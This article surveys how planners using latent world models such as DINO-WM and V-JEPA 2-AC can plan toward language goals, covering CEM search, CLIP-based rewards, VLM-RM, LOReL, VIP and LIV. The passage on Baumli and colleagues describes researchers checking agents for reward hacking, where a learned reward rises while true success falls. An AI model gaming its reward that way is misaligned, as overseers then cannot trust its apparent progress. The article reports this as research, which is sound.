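# Language goals for planners that use latent world models

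## How a latent world model plans toward a goal, and why the goal is usually a picture

A world model is a neural network that predicts how a scene will change when an agent acts in it. A robot can plan with such a model by proposing many action sequences, predicting where each would lead, and carrying out the one with the best predicted outcome. Some world models predict the pixels of future video frames. A latent world model instead encodes each observation as one or more feature vectors, called the latent state, and predicts future latent states. Many recent latent world models follow the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which Yann LeCun proposed in 2022. A JEPA learns to predict the representation of a future or hidden input without having to generate the input itself.

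A planner searches for the best predicted outcome by minimizing a number called the planning cost. In most latent world models, this cost is computed from a goal image, a picture of the desired end state. But people usually express what they want from a robot in a sentence. Attempts to plan from a sentence keep most of the planning process described below and replace the cost.

### The encoder and the predictor

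The model has two parts. An encoder turns a camera image into a latent state, and a predictor takes recent latent states plus an action and outputs the next latent state.

*DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) uses a pretrained encoder, DINOv2, which is an image network trained without captions. DINOv2 divides the image into a 14 × 14 grid of patches and returns a vector of 384 numbers for each, so a latent state in DINO-WM is 196 vectors. The researchers froze the encoder and trained only the predictor, a transformer of about 19 million parameters, on recorded trajectories. The training loss is the squared difference between the predicted next latent state and the encoder's output for the actual next frame. DINO-WM uses no reward or task description at any point.

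When Zhou and colleagues replaced DINOv2's separate patch vectors with its single summary vector, success fell from 0.90 to 0.44 on PushT, a task in which a disc pushes a T-shaped block into a target pose. This matters for language goals because the usual way to match an image with text also compresses the image into one vector.

Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, built the same kind of system for a real robot arm. Their encoder, with up to a billion parameters, learned from more than a million hours of internet video by predicting the features of masked regions. They then froze it and trained a 300-million-parameter predictor on under 62 hours of video of a Franka arm, including failed attempts. They called the resulting model V-JEPA 2-AC (for "action-conditioned"). Each action is seven numbers that give the change in the gripper's position, orientation and opening. Part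 of the training feeds the predictor its own output and penalises the error two steps ahead, because a planner will also feed the predictor its own output.

### The planning loop

A rollout is the latent future that an action sequence should produce. The planner computes it by applying the predictor repeatedly, using each output as the next input. Trying every sequence is impossible, so both systems search with the cross-entropy method (CEM). One planning step runs as follows.

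1. Encode the current camera image and the goal image.
2. Sample a population of action sequences from a Gaussian distribution.
3. Roll each sequence out in latent space.
4. Compute the cost of each predicted future.
5. Keep the few cheapest sequences, refit the mean and spread of the Gaussian to them, and sample again.
6. After a fixed number of rounds, execute the first action or first few actions, take a new image, and start over.

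Control engineers call replanning (step 6) model predictive control, and it compensates for much of the model's prediction error. In the Wall environment, where an agent must pass through a door between two rooms, Zhou and colleagues measured a success rate of 0.74 when the agent executed a whole plan without new observations and 0.96 when it replanned. On PushT the gain was smaller, from 0.86 to 0.90.

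As *Bilinear World Models* (2026) points out, CEM treats the world model as a black box, using only the value of the cost and no derivatives. On PushT, without replanning, CEM reached 0.86 and gradient descent through the model reached 0.28, although gradient descent should in theory be more efficient. Terver, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared four optimisers in *What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?* and also found CEM best for both simulated navigation and real manipulation.

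Any scorer that returns a number can go into step 4, including one that scores futures against a language goal. But the search calls the scorer many times. V-JEPA 2-AC samples 800 sequences in each of 10 rounds, so it scores 8,000 futures for a single robot action, which takes 16 seconds on one consumer graphics card. Planning through Cosmos, a model that generates video, took four minutes per action with a tenth as many samples. A slow scorer would cancel out much of the time saved by latent prediction.

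### The image-goal cost

Write ẑ for the predicted latent state at the end of a rollout and g for the encoded goal image. The cost in DINO-WM is the squared distance between them:

C = ‖ẑ − g‖²

V-JEPA 2-AC sums the absolute differences instead. In both cases, the same frozen encoder produces the current state and the goal, so the predicted future and the goal are in the same space and can be subtracted. *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (Strohm, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) averages the distance over the whole rollout and reports that scoring only the last state does far worse on its benchmark of small objects.

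With this cost function, a new task requires only a new picture, without a new reward function, demonstrations of the task or retraining. Over 50 random pairs of start and goal per environment, DINO-WM succeeded on 98% of point-maze trials, 92% of arm-reaching trials and 90% of PushT trials. DreamerV3, an established world model, succeeded on 30% of PushT trials, but the comparison withheld the reward signal it normally learns from. V-JEPA 2-AC controlled robot arms in two laboratories that its training data did not cover. It reached the target position every time, and it picked up and placed a cup in 80% of trials and a box in 65%. Octo, a robot policy that accepts goal images and that the team had fine-tuned on video of the same type of arm, succeeded in 15% and 10%. Each laboratory ran only ten trials per object, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap is wide.

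Assran and colleagues also plotted the cost for one reaching task over a range of sideways and forward motions. The cost varied fairly smoothly, and the motion with the lowest cost was in the right direction but about half as long as the true motion. A search with replanning can tolerate this error.

### What is wrong with a picture

The goal picture must exist before the robot acts. In a simulator this is easy, because the program can render any state. In a kitchen, somebody has to do the robot's task first by putting the cup on the plate, then photograph the scene through the robot's camera and put the cup back.

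Specifying the goal as a picture is harder for tasks with several stages. Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Grounded World Model* that V-JEPA 2-AC needs two sub-goal images besides the final one for a single pick-and-place. The first shows the gripper holding the object, and the second shows the object near its destination. The planner works toward the first for 4 time steps, the second for 10 and the final picture for 4. The 80% above was therefore achieved with a person dividing the task into stages and setting how long the planner spent on each. In *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), the same kind of planner failed at pick-and-place when given only the final picture. Adding a second, coarser level of planning removed the need for sub-goal images, but that system still needs a picture of the end state.

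A goal picture also specifies more than the task requires. It fixes the arm's pose and the position of every irrelevant object, and a distance in latent space can include differences in all these details. According to *H-JEPA* (2026), a latent rich enough to model fast motion gives a poor objective for goal matching when the goal is more abstract than the state, such as reaching a location in any pose.

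Turning a block to an exact angle is easy to show in a picture but tedious to describe, and Zhou and colleagues count reliance on language as a weakness of text-conditioned video models for such goals. For everyday instructions, though, language is more convenient. Assran and colleagues list image goals among the limitations of their own system and call language the more natural interface. Larger models have not changed this practice so far. *RoboJEPA* (2026), with a predictor of 8 billion parameters, still plans toward an encoded goal image.

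### Reward, value and cost

Three kinds of score appear in this literature, and papers do not always distinguish them. A reward scores the present state or step. A value estimates the total reward still to come from a state. A cost is the number the planner minimises, and it may or may not be derived from a reward or value. *Model-Predictive Control via Cross-Entropy and Gradient-Based Optimization* (2020) describes the reward form of CEM, which ranks action sequences by the sum of their predicted rewards. The negative of that sum is a cost, as are the negative value of the last predicted state and the distance to a goal image, which involves no reward. Terver and colleagues' definition of a JEPA world model excludes reward and value outputs, so the cost has to come from outside the model.

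A robot must put a cup on a plate, and its reward is 1 once the cup rests there and 0 before. When the gripper closes around the cup, the reward is still 0, but the value should rise because success is now more likely. The distance to the goal image, which the planner tries to minimize, may also rise, because the arm is now bent over the cup, while in the image it has let go and withdrawn. A planner that looks only a step or two ahead would then avoid the grasp. A person can work around this by supplying sub-goal images. Another remedy is to shape the latent space so that distance approximates a value for the given goal, an approach that *VJEPA* (2026), a paper on a probabilistic kind of JEPA, attributes to Destrade and colleagues.

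Scores from language have the same problem. A score that is high when the cup is on the plate may be useless for planning how to get it there.

### Why image features cannot be compared with a sentence

Suppose the goal is the sentence "put the cup on the plate" instead of a picture. DINOv2 accepts only images, so g has to come from another network that takes text as input. Even if that network's vectors were the right size, their distance from ẑ would be meaningless.

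DINO-WM's success with goal images does not show which direction in its latent space corresponds to "cup on the plate". Suppose we rotate every feature vector by the same fixed rotation, and rotate the predictor's inputs and outputs to match. All distances between latent states stay the same, so the planner scores every plan as before and image-goal planning works exactly as well. But the distance from a latent state to a fixed text vector changes, and a different rotation would change it differently.

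The features may still contain what the sentence describes. Assran and colleagues connected V-JEPA 2's encoder to a large language model through further training and got strong results on questions about video, so the features must hold a good deal of content that words can describe. The planner lacks a way to match words to that content.

### Contrastive training and cosine similarity

CLIP-style models learn such a correspondence from the start. For *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) collected 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet and trained an image encoder and a text encoder together. Both encoders output vectors of the same size, scaled to length one.

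Training works on batches of N matching pairs. The inner product of every image vector with every text vector gives an N × N table of scores sᵢⱼ. The N entries on the diagonal belong to real pairs and the other N² − N to false ones. For image i the loss is

−log [ exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) ]

where τ is a learned constant that sets how sharply differences in score count. This is the ordinary loss for a multiple-choice question: which of these N texts came with this image? The same question runs the other way, from each text to the N images, and the total loss averages the two directions. Minimising it pulls matching vectors together and pushes the others apart. With the batch size of 32,768 that Radford's team used, each batch sets 32,768 true pairs against more than a billion false ones.

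The score sᵢⱼ is a cosine similarity, the inner product of two vectors of length one. It equals 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. It measures how well a text fits an image compared with the alternatives. Adding the same constant to every score in the table leaves the loss unchanged, so the training objective sets no threshold above which a description counts as true. The objective also does not include progress through a task. Video-language embedding models, which are trained to retrieve videos from text, compare text with clips in the same way.

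### A worked example

In a two-dimensional example with invented numbers, the instruction "put the cup on the plate" has the text vector g = (0.6, 0.8). The planner has rolled out three action sequences, and a model has turned each predicted future into a unit vector. The cost of each sequence is the negative cosine of the angle between its vector and g.

| Predicted future | Vector | Cosine with g | Cost |
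|---|---|---|---|
| A: the arm pushes the plate away | (1, 0) | 0.60 | −0.60 |
| B: the cup ends on the plate | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.96 | −0.96 |
| C: the cup ends beside the plate | (0, 1) | 0.80 | −0.80 |

For B, the calculation is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96. B has the lowest cost, so the planner executes it. A CEM search that keeps two of the three candidates would keep B and C, then sample around them in the next round.

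For vectors of length one, squared distance equals 2 − 2 × cosine, which gives 0.80, 0.08 and 0.40 here, the same ranking as cosine similarity. This cost therefore has the same form as the goal-image cost, but the target is a sentence and the distance is measured in a space where sentences can be targets.

The choice can be wrong because of either the score or the prediction. If the embedding model had placed C at (0.6, 0.8), its cosine would be 1.00 and the robot would leave the cup on the table, however accurate the prediction. The prediction can also be false when the score is sound. *EpicWorldModel* (Feng, Ost and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot looking for a fridge outside its field of view. A predictor that allows only one future places the fridge where it stood in the training data, and the planner sends the robot there.

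Researchers have tried five ways to turn an instruction into a planning cost. The most direct uses an off-the-shelf CLIP model to score each state by its cosine similarity with the instruction. Others learn a language-conditioned value from video of robots and people, so that the score should rise as the task advances. Li and colleagues train the world model in the visual latent space of a video-language embedding model and use that model's frozen final stage to compare predicted futures with text. LAGO, the system in *Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning* (2026), turns the instruction into target states in the world model's own latent space and plans toward them. Other systems ask a generative vision-language model, one that answers in words, to judge the predicted futures.

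## Scoring states with an off-the-shelf CLIP model

A CLIP-style model has already learned to match images with descriptions, so the cosine similarity between the embeddings of a text such as "a cup on a plate" and the robot's camera image could serve as a reward with no further training. Nobody has to write a reward function, record demonstrations or label successes, and a new task requires only one sentence. Scoring also takes little compute, because the sentence needs encoding only once and each state then takes one pass through the image encoder and one inner product. Whenever somebody trains a better CLIP model for other purposes, the reward should improve too.

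Researchers have tested this idea mostly with reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions, receives a reward, and adjusts its policy (the network that chooses its actions) to collect more reward. Planning with a world model is different, but it uses the score in a similar way, so a planner will have as much trouble as a learner if high scores do not correspond to success.

### Early attempts

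The first results for text were poor. In *Can Foundation Models Perform Zero-Shot Task Specification For Robot Manipulation?*, Cui, Niekum and colleagues (2022) ranked images from recorded attempts at tasks in a simulated kitchen, such as opening a microwave, by their similarity to a goal. They then checked how many of the 25 best matches showed the finished task. With CLIP, 90.8% did when the goal was a photo from the same kitchen, 60.7% when it was a photo from the internet, and 41.9% when it was a hand drawing. With a text goal, only 9.8% did, slightly below the 11.4% expected by chance. When the pool mixed images from all the tasks, text found no correct image at all. CLIP could evidently match images of a finished task with each other but not with a text description of it.

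Text worked better when the goal was the posture of a single object. In *Zero-Shot Reward Specification via Grounded Natural Language*, Mahmoudieh, Pathak and Darrell (2022) trained an agent to balance a double inverted pendulum, using only the inner product of CLIP's image and text vectors as the reward. The agent did slightly better than one trained on the simulator's own reward. They attributed this to chance and to the simulator's reward not being tuned for learning from images. The same score failed on three tasks that depended on the objects' relative positions: pushing one puck close to another, stacking a block on another, and placing a block to the right of another. For a yellow object "close to" a blue one, the score rose as the objects approached each other but fell for the image in which they were closest.

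To fix this, they trained their own CLIP-style model to replace the off-the-shelf one. To make the training captions, they used CLIP to locate each named object in an image, then wrote phrases such as "on the left of" by rule from the coordinates. The reward was 1 if the goal text matched the image better than the competing texts did, and 0 otherwise. With this reward, agents did as well on the three tasks as agents rewarded from the true object positions.

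Other groups scored video instead of single images. In *MineDojo* (2022), Fan, Wang and colleagues trained a model called MineCLIP on 640,000 clips of people playing the game Minecraft, paired with what the players were saying. MineCLIP compares the agent's last 16 frames with the goal text. On eight hunting, harvesting and combat tasks, agents trained with MineCLIP plus a bonus for real success did about as well overall as agents with hand-written rewards, though results varied widely by task. The MineCLIP agents milked a cow in 64.5% of trials, against 62.8% for the hand-written reward, but hunted a sheep in only 8.1%, against 41.9%. Agents trained with the original CLIP never succeeded at any of the eight tasks, including fighting a spider, where agents trained with only the success bonus won 47.8% of the time. On that task, the CLIP signal was worse than no signal. The team suspects that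 CLIP failed because Minecraft's animals look too unlike real ones.

Even MineCLIP's scores had to be processed before an agent could learn from them. In *Do Embodied Agents Dream of Pixelated Sheep* (2023), Nottingham and colleagues subtracted a fixed offset from the score and smoothed it over 50 steps. They gave the agent a score-based reward only when the score reached a new maximum for the episode, and added a reward of 1 for obtaining the item.

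*RoboCLIP* (Sontakke, Zhang et al., 2023) scores a whole episode at once. A video model trained on instructional videos of people turns 32 frames sampled from the episode into one vector. The agent receives the inner product of this vector and the text vector as a reward at the end of the episode, and no reward before then. With texts such as "robot closing green drawer", agents learned to close a drawer, close a door and press a button in simulation before seeing any true reward. When the team replaced the video model with an image CLIP model and scored only the last frame, the reward gave no useful signal. They suggest that a still image lacks information about motion and task completion.

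### VLM-RM and the baseline prompt

Missing motion cannot be the whole explanation, because Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents successfully on still images. They call their method VLM-RM. Its basic reward is the plain cosine. If s is the unit vector for the current image and g the unit vector for the goal text, then

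R(s) = s · g

An image vector also encodes much that has nothing to do with the task, such as the background or the lighting, and these can move the cosine up or down. To reduce their influence, the researchers added an optional second text, the baseline prompt, which describes the scene without the goal. For the goal "a humanoid robot kneeling", the baseline is "a humanoid robot". The direction from the baseline vector b to the goal vector g should then stand for kneeling. They project s onto the line through b and g, mix the projection with the original vector, and score the result by its distance from the goal:

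R(s) = 1 − ½ ‖α · proj(s) + (1 − α) · s − g‖²

This is called goal-baseline regularization, and α sets its strength. The formula reduces to the plain cosine at α = 0 and depends only on the position along the line at α = 1.

An example with invented three-dimensional vectors shows the effect. The first number represents how clearly the image shows a humanoid robot, the second represents kneeling, and the third represents the background. The baseline text has the vector b = (0.8, −0.6, 0) and the goal text has g = (0.8, 0.6, 0). The line through them contains every point whose first number is 0.8 and whose third is 0, so projecting an image vector onto it keeps the second number but sets the first to 0.8 and the third to 0.

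| Image | Vector | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: robot kneels, cluttered background | (0.48, 0.6, 0.64) | 0.74 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| B: robot crouches, plain background | (1, 0, 0) | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

Plain cosine similarity ranks the crouching robot first because the clutter makes A less similar to the goal text. Half-strength regularization is enough to reverse the order.

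At full strength, an image with the vector (0, 0.6, 0.8), which shows no robot, also projects exactly onto g and scores 1.00, although its plain cosine is 0.36. Rocamonde and colleagues acknowledge that the line may not capture everything relevant, so they leave α adjustable.

### What the agents learned

The researchers began with two standard control problems. In CartPole, the agent balances a pole on a cart, and the goal prompt was "pole vertically upright on top of the cart". In MountainCar, it drives a car up a hill, and the prompt was "a car at the peak of the mountain, next to the yellow flag". They removed the rule that ends an episode on success or failure. Otherwise, the agent could learn to keep the pole up from any positive reward, since a longer episode gives more total reward.

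In CartPole, the CLIP score peaked with the pole upright, with or without regularization. In MountainCar, it peaked in roughly the right place but was badly shaped elsewhere, and agents failed to learn. The default game draws the hill as a bare line. With a realistically rendered mountain and car, plus regularization, the score rose toward the peak much as the hill does. Agents then solved both problems in 100% of trials for most values of α.

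The main experiment used a simulated humanoid and eight poses, most of which would be hard to define in code. The team used the first one-sentence prompt they tried for each pose. For each pose, they trained an agent for 10 million steps with the plain cosine (α = 0) and chose the version with the highest CLIP reward across four training runs. One of the researchers then watched 100 episodes and counted an episode as a success if the humanoid held the pose for at least half of it.

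| Pose | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Kneeling | 100% |
| Lotus position | 100% |
| Standing up | 100% |
| Arms raised | 100% |
| Side splits | 100% |
| Hands on hips | 64% |
| Arms crossed | 0% |
| Standing on one leg | 0% |

These results are impressive for a reward that took one sentence per task to specify. An outside rater would have made them more convincing, but a lotus position is hard to mistake. Standing on one leg may be impossible in this simulator because the humanoid's feet are round. The other two failures are more informative. A humanoid with its arms crossed looks much like one that is just standing, and the researchers suspect that CLIP cannot tell such similar poses apart. Many household goals differ just as little from their near misses, such as a cup being beside a plate instead of on it.

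Regularization did not help with the three failed poses. Setting α = 0.2 gave about the same results as the plain cosine, and higher values gave worse results. So the baseline prompt helped in MountainCar but did not contribute to the humanoid successes.

The scene's appearance mattered more. With the simulator's original colours and camera, the kneeling agent succeeded in 36% of episodes. More realistic textures raised this to 91%, and a better camera position to 100%.

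### Larger models give better rewards

Rocamonde and colleagues repeated the kneeling task with four CLIP models of increasing size. They measured each reward in two ways. One was to train an agent with it. The other was to compare its scores with human labels of which images showed the humanoid kneeling, using the EPIC distance. For a goal that a state either meets or does not, this distance depends only on the correlation ρ between score and label:

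D = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The distance is 0 for perfect agreement and about 0.71 for no correlation. It fell smoothly as the models grew, and regularization helped the smaller ones most. The trained agents' success rate, however, jumped from 0% with each of the three smaller models to 100% with ViT-bigG-14, then the largest publicly available CLIP model.

A correlation measures agreement across all the labelled images, but an agent looks for the states with the highest scores. A reward can therefore separate kneeling from other poses fairly well on average and still give its highest score to the wrong pose. Average agreement alone is not enough to show that CLIP would work as a planning objective.

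Model size may also explain some of the earlier failures. Mahmoudieh and colleagues used a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image encoder, the same kind as the smallest of these four.

### A yes-or-no reward from competing descriptions

The plain cosine sets no threshold for success. Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, therefore score the image against the goal text and a set of alternative texts. They convert the scores into a probability for the goal, using the same fraction as CLIP's training loss:

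p = exp(s · g / τ) / Σ exp(s · g′ / τ)

The sum runs over the goal and all the alternatives, and τ controls how much small differences count. The reward is 1 if p exceeds a threshold β and 0 otherwise. A reward of 1 ends the episode. The alternatives are other tasks possible in the same environment. They are drawn at random and held fixed during training so that the same image always gets the same reward.

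In this example, the goal is "a cup on a plate", and the alternatives are "a cup beside a plate" and "an empty plate". The numbers are again invented, with τ = 0.01 and β = 0.5.

| Image | On | Beside | Empty | p | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup on the plate | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.95 | 1 |
| Cup beside the plate | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0 |

The second image has the higher cosine with the goal, perhaps because it shows both objects more clearly, so the plain score would rank it first. Comparing the goal with the alternatives correctly ranks it lower, because "beside" fits that image even better than the goal does. This only works if "beside" is on the list of alternatives. Baumli and colleagues drew their alternatives from a known set of tasks and left generating them with a language model to future work.

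The researchers tested the reward in two settings. Playhouse is a simulated home, shown in first-person view, where the agent has to find an object, lift it, or put it near another object. AndroidEnv is an emulated phone on which the agent has to open the right app, either from a set of ten common apps or from a larger set with fifty more. The researchers trained the agents without the true reward and tested them on held-out goals. In both settings the true reward rose along with the CLIP reward, but a steady gap remained because CLIP sometimes gave a reward when the agent hadn't succeeded. The researchers looked for reward hacking, in which the CLIP reward keeps rising while the true reward falls, and saw none within their training budget. A later section discusses how far this result extends to a planner.

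In Playhouse, too, CLIP models identified successes in recorded episodes more accurately as they grew from 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and the agents trained on them earned more true reward. Two teams with different rewards and environments found the same trend, so it is one of the better supported findings about CLIP rewards.

Wording also mattered. On the phone tasks, "Screenshot of [app] on Android" made a better reward than "Open [app]". The researchers attribute this to internet captions, which usually describe pictures and seldom give commands. A system that takes the instruction "put the cup on the plate" should therefore probably rewrite it as "a cup on a plate" before encoding it.

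### From a training reward to a planning cost

All of these experiments either trained a policy or picked images from a collection, and none searched over predicted futures. Rocamonde and colleagues needed 10 million training steps for each new sentence, whereas a planner with a good world model would need none. But searching over predicted futures differs from these experiments in two ways.

First, CLIP's image encoder needs pixels, which a latent predictor does not produce. A decoder could be trained to turn predicted latent states back into images for CLIP to score, but this would lose much of the speed of latent prediction. In *Reward-Zero*, Zhang, Alchaer and colleagues (2026) measured about 5 milliseconds per image for a small CLIP model. At that rate, scoring the 8,000 futures that V-JEPA 2-AC evaluates for one action would take 40 seconds one at a time, plus decoding time, though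 batching would shorten this. Decoded images may also look less natural than camera images, and CLIP rewards worked much less well in artificial-looking scenes in both the humanoid and mountain car tasks.

Another option is to make predictions in CLIP's own space, where the score is a single inner product. But CLIP's final output is one vector per image, and DINO-WM did far worse with a single vector than with patches. The predictor can avoid this by predicting the patch features inside the image encoder, which the encoder's last layers then compress into one vector. Li and colleagues do something similar with a video model.

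A third possibility is to train a small network that translates the world model's latent states into CLIP vectors. Running both encoders on the same frames produces matching pairs for training, without any captions. But the network cannot recover information missing from the latent state, and its errors add to those of the predictor.

The second change is to the shape of the score. Reinforcement learning can train a good policy from a reward that comes only at the end, because it gradually learns which earlier actions led to that reward. A planner that looks only a few steps ahead has no such learning process to connect its actions to a later reward.

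In MountainCar, the car has too weak an engine to climb the hill directly, so it must first back up the opposite slope to gain speed. The best version of the CLIP score rises as the car nears the flag, so backing away lowers it. Rocamonde's agents still solved the task because they also learned values, which estimate future reward. A planner with a short horizon that used the same score as its cost would keep pushing toward the flag and stay in the valley.

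The yes-or-no reward of Baumli and colleagues is worse in this respect. If no sampled sequence reaches the plate within the planner's horizon, every future scores 0 and CEM cannot rank them. A planner could use p without the threshold, which at least distinguishes near misses from distant ones. The thresholded version would still be useful for deciding when the task is done. RoboCLIP's score suits a planner only if the planner can assemble most of an episode by joining the frames already observed to the ones it predicts.

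Whether CLIP scores rise before the goal is something researchers can check directly, and Zhang and colleagues did so on a small scale. They took six successful episodes from five simulated robot tasks and picked out the frames at 0%, 33%, 66% and 100% of the way to completion. Their score is

0.7 × (similarity to the goal text) − 0.3 × (similarity to the first frame)

The second term penalises states that still look like the start. The score rose in 13 of the 18 steps from one frame to the next. It was higher at the end than at the start in all six episodes, but it rose at every step in only two.

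Even these figures may overstate how much the text helps. The first frame is identical to itself, so it takes the full penalty, and any visible change raises the second term whether or not it helps with the task. Knocking the cup off the table would raise it too. All the frames also came from successful episodes and were a third of the task apart, while a planner has to choose between futures that differ by a step or two and mostly don't advance the task.

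The score tracked progress best when the change was large, as with a drawer opening, and did worse with small objects. When the task was to insert a peg into a hole, the peg was about 7 pixels long in the image that CLIP received, short enough to fit inside one of the 32-pixel patches into which the encoder divides the image. Zhang and colleagues suggest encoders with smaller patches for such tasks. In their training experiments, they added the CLIP score to a hand-written reward, and a simulated four-legged robot then learned to reach a target more reliably than with the hand-written reward alone.

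Even with finer patches, CLIP would not learn the order of events. LIV, a model trained on captioned video of people and robots, uses the order of events in the video to learn a score that should increase as a task advances.

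## Learning a language-conditioned value from robot and human video

A planner can use a caption match to check whether a state fits the instruction, but not to measure how far an unfinished task is from completion. Video can supply that measure. If a recording of somebody putting a cup on a plate ends in success, its later frames are usually closer to completion than its earlier ones. A training algorithm can therefore use frame order as a label to learn a score that rises over the recording, so nobody has to mark which moments count as progress. A caption for the whole recording links the score to a sentence describing the task.

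### A completion classifier inside a planner

The most direct early predecessor of today's language-goal planners is LOReL (Language-conditioned Offline Reward Learning). *Learning Language-Conditioned Robot Behavior from Offline Data and Crowd-Sourced Annotation* (Nair, Mitchell et al., 2021) combined a learned predictive model, a CEM search and a cost function derived from a sentence.

The cost comes from a classifier that takes an initial image, a later image and the instruction, and outputs the probability that the change between the two images completes the instruction. The initial image matters for a command such as "move right", because the later image alone can't show which way something moved.

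The training data are recorded robot episodes, which need not show the robot doing anything useful. Annotators write a command that describes what happened in each episode. A positive example consists of this command, a frame from near the start of the episode and a frame from near the end. Some negative examples pair the command with frames from an episode labelled with a different command. Others use the right episode but swap the two frames. Swapped frames from an "open the drawer" episode show the drawer closing, with the same drawer and arm in view, so the classifier can reject them only by learning the direction of the change.

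For planning, Nair and colleagues trained a video-prediction model on all the episodes, without the descriptions. The model predicts pixels, so it is not a latent world model, but the CEM planning loop is the same. The classifier scores the last predicted image against the initial one.

In simulation, the team recorded 50,000 episodes of a robot arm moving randomly at a table with a drawer, a tap and two mugs, and a program wrote the descriptions. LOReL succeeded in 56% of trials on six commands from the training data, and in 46% when volunteers had freely reworded the commands, for example as "spin nozzle left". It tolerated new wording largely because it used a frozen, pretrained sentence encoder. When the team instead trained the same text network from scratch, LOReL succeeded in 40% of trials with the original commands but only 21% with the reworded ones.

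The researchers also gave the planner goal images instead of sentences. When the cost was the pixel distance to the goal image, the planner did about as well as random actions, because it matched the arm's position without moving the objects. A perceptual similarity measure did better but was still about 30% behind LOReL. A distance between DINOv2 features is a stronger cost than either, so goal images would probably come closer to LOReL today.

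For the real robot, Nair and colleagues reused 3,000 episodes from another project, in which a robot learned by trial and error at a desk. They collected 6,000 descriptions through a crowd-working site. The table shows success over ten trials per command, with and without the swapped frames in training.

| Command | LOReL | Without swapped frames |
|---|---|---|
| Open the left drawer | 90% | 30% |
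| Open the right drawer | 40% | 0% |
| Move the stapler | 50% | 0% |
| Reach the marker | 70% | 70% |
| Reach the cabinet | 80% | 80% |
| Average | 66% | 36% |

The swapped frames mattered for all three commands that required moving an object, where without them a classifier could respond to the mere presence of a drawer or stapler. They made no difference when the robot only had to reach something. The pattern is clear, although ten trials are few.

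LOReL uses frame order only coarsely. Its classifier isn't trained on frames from the middle of an episode, so it never learns how a half-open drawer should compare with a closed one. Nair and colleagues note that such classifiers tend to overfit and give a sparse signal, and they randomly distorted the training images to counter this. A classifier that compares two images also cannot judge how the robot moved between them, which a command like "move in a circle slowly" would require.

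### Learning the number of steps remaining

*VIP* (Value-Implicit Pre-training; Ma, Sodhani and colleagues, 2022) also learns from the middle frames. It treats every video as an attempt to reach its last frame, g. Each frame before g earns a reward of −1, and g earns 0. The value of a frame is then minus the number of steps left, with each later step discounted by a further factor of γ. For γ = 0.98, the values one, two and three steps before the goal are −1, −1.98 and −2.94.

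An ordinary reinforcement-learning method would search for the policy with the highest total reward, with a penalty for straying from the recorded behaviour. Videos of people contain no record of actions in a form a robot could use, so there is no policy to learn. Ma and colleagues therefore switch to the dual problem, an equivalent optimisation in which the unknown is the value function V instead of the policy. If each action has one definite outcome, the actions drop out of the dual and only frames remain:

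max over φ, min over V:  (1 − γ) E[V(o₀)] + log E[exp(r + γV(o′) − V(o))]

Here φ is the image encoder, o₀ is the first frame of a video, o and o′ are two successive frames, r is the reward at o, and E is an average over the training videos. V is always evaluated with respect to the goal g of the same video.

To avoid training a separate value network, the researchers replace V with a similarity S between the embeddings of the frame and the goal. In VIP, S is minus the distance between them. That leaves only the encoder to train. Reversing the sign turns the maximisation into a loss, and moving the minus sign inside the exponential gives an upper bound on that loss that is easier to compute:

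L = (1 − γ) E[−S(o₀, g)] + log E[exp(S(o, g) + 1 − γS(o′, g))]

The first term pulls the first frame of a video toward its last frame in the embedding space. Alone, it could collapse all the frames to a single point, so the second term compares neighbouring frames to prevent this. If S is a correct value, the earlier frame is one step further from the goal, so S(o, g) = −1 + γS(o′, g) and the exponent is 0. Suppose the encoder gives both frames the value −1.98. The exponent becomes −1.98 + 1 + 1.94 = 0.96, and the loss rises. Training can reduce the loss by lowering the earlier frame's value or raising the later one's, and either change makes the value increase along the video. The exponential gives the largest violations the most weight.

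Ma and colleagues trained VIP on first-person videos of people's daily activities from the Ego4D collection, then froze it. They tested it in FrankaKitchen, a simulated kitchen with a robot arm, on 12 tasks viewed from three camera positions. Each goal was a picture, and a search tried out action sequences in the simulator itself and scored them with VIP. The search succeeded about 30% of the time, although VIP's training videos showed no robots, and a larger search raised this to 44%. On 8 of the 12 tasks, VIP's reward from at least one camera position correlated highly with a reward that engineers had written using the objects' true positions.

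### Replacing the goal frame with a sentence

*LIV* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) extended this method to text. The obvious way to do this is to replace the goal frame's embedding with that of the video's caption l, so that S(o, l) becomes the value of frame o for that caption.

The researchers then proved that this loss contains CLIP's loss as a special case. Take a video that consists of one frame repeated. Since o and o′ are now identical, the exponent simplifies to 1 + (1 − γ)S(o, l), and the loss as a whole becomes

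−log [ exp((1 − γ)S(g, l)) / E exp((1 − γ)S(g′, l)) ] + 1

where g′ ranges over the final frames in the training data. LIV defines S as the cosine similarity divided by 1 − γ, which cancels the factors of 1 − γ. What remains is a contrastive loss that matches each caption with the right picture. Contrastive training is thus a kind of value learning on videos in which nothing moves.

LIV's final loss adds two parts with equal weight. One is VIP's loss with the last frame as the goal, which arranges the frames of a video by their distance from the end. The other is the contrastive loss, which places the caption near the last frame of its own video and away from the last frames of others. A frame near the end of the video should then also be near the caption, so the text score can indirectly reflect the order of the frames. During pre-training, Ma and colleagues also kept the value loss with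 the caption as the goal, because it gave better models in preliminary trials.

They started from a CLIP model and trained it on EPIC-KITCHENS, a collection of 90,000 captioned clips of people working in kitchens. On new videos, including some of robots, the distance between the current frame and the caption usually shrank as the task advanced. In one video, the distance rose briefly when a robot putting a hat on a bottle lifted the hat higher than necessary. The distance curves were less smooth for captions than for goal images, and on some robot videos the distance to the caption did not track the task's progress at all.

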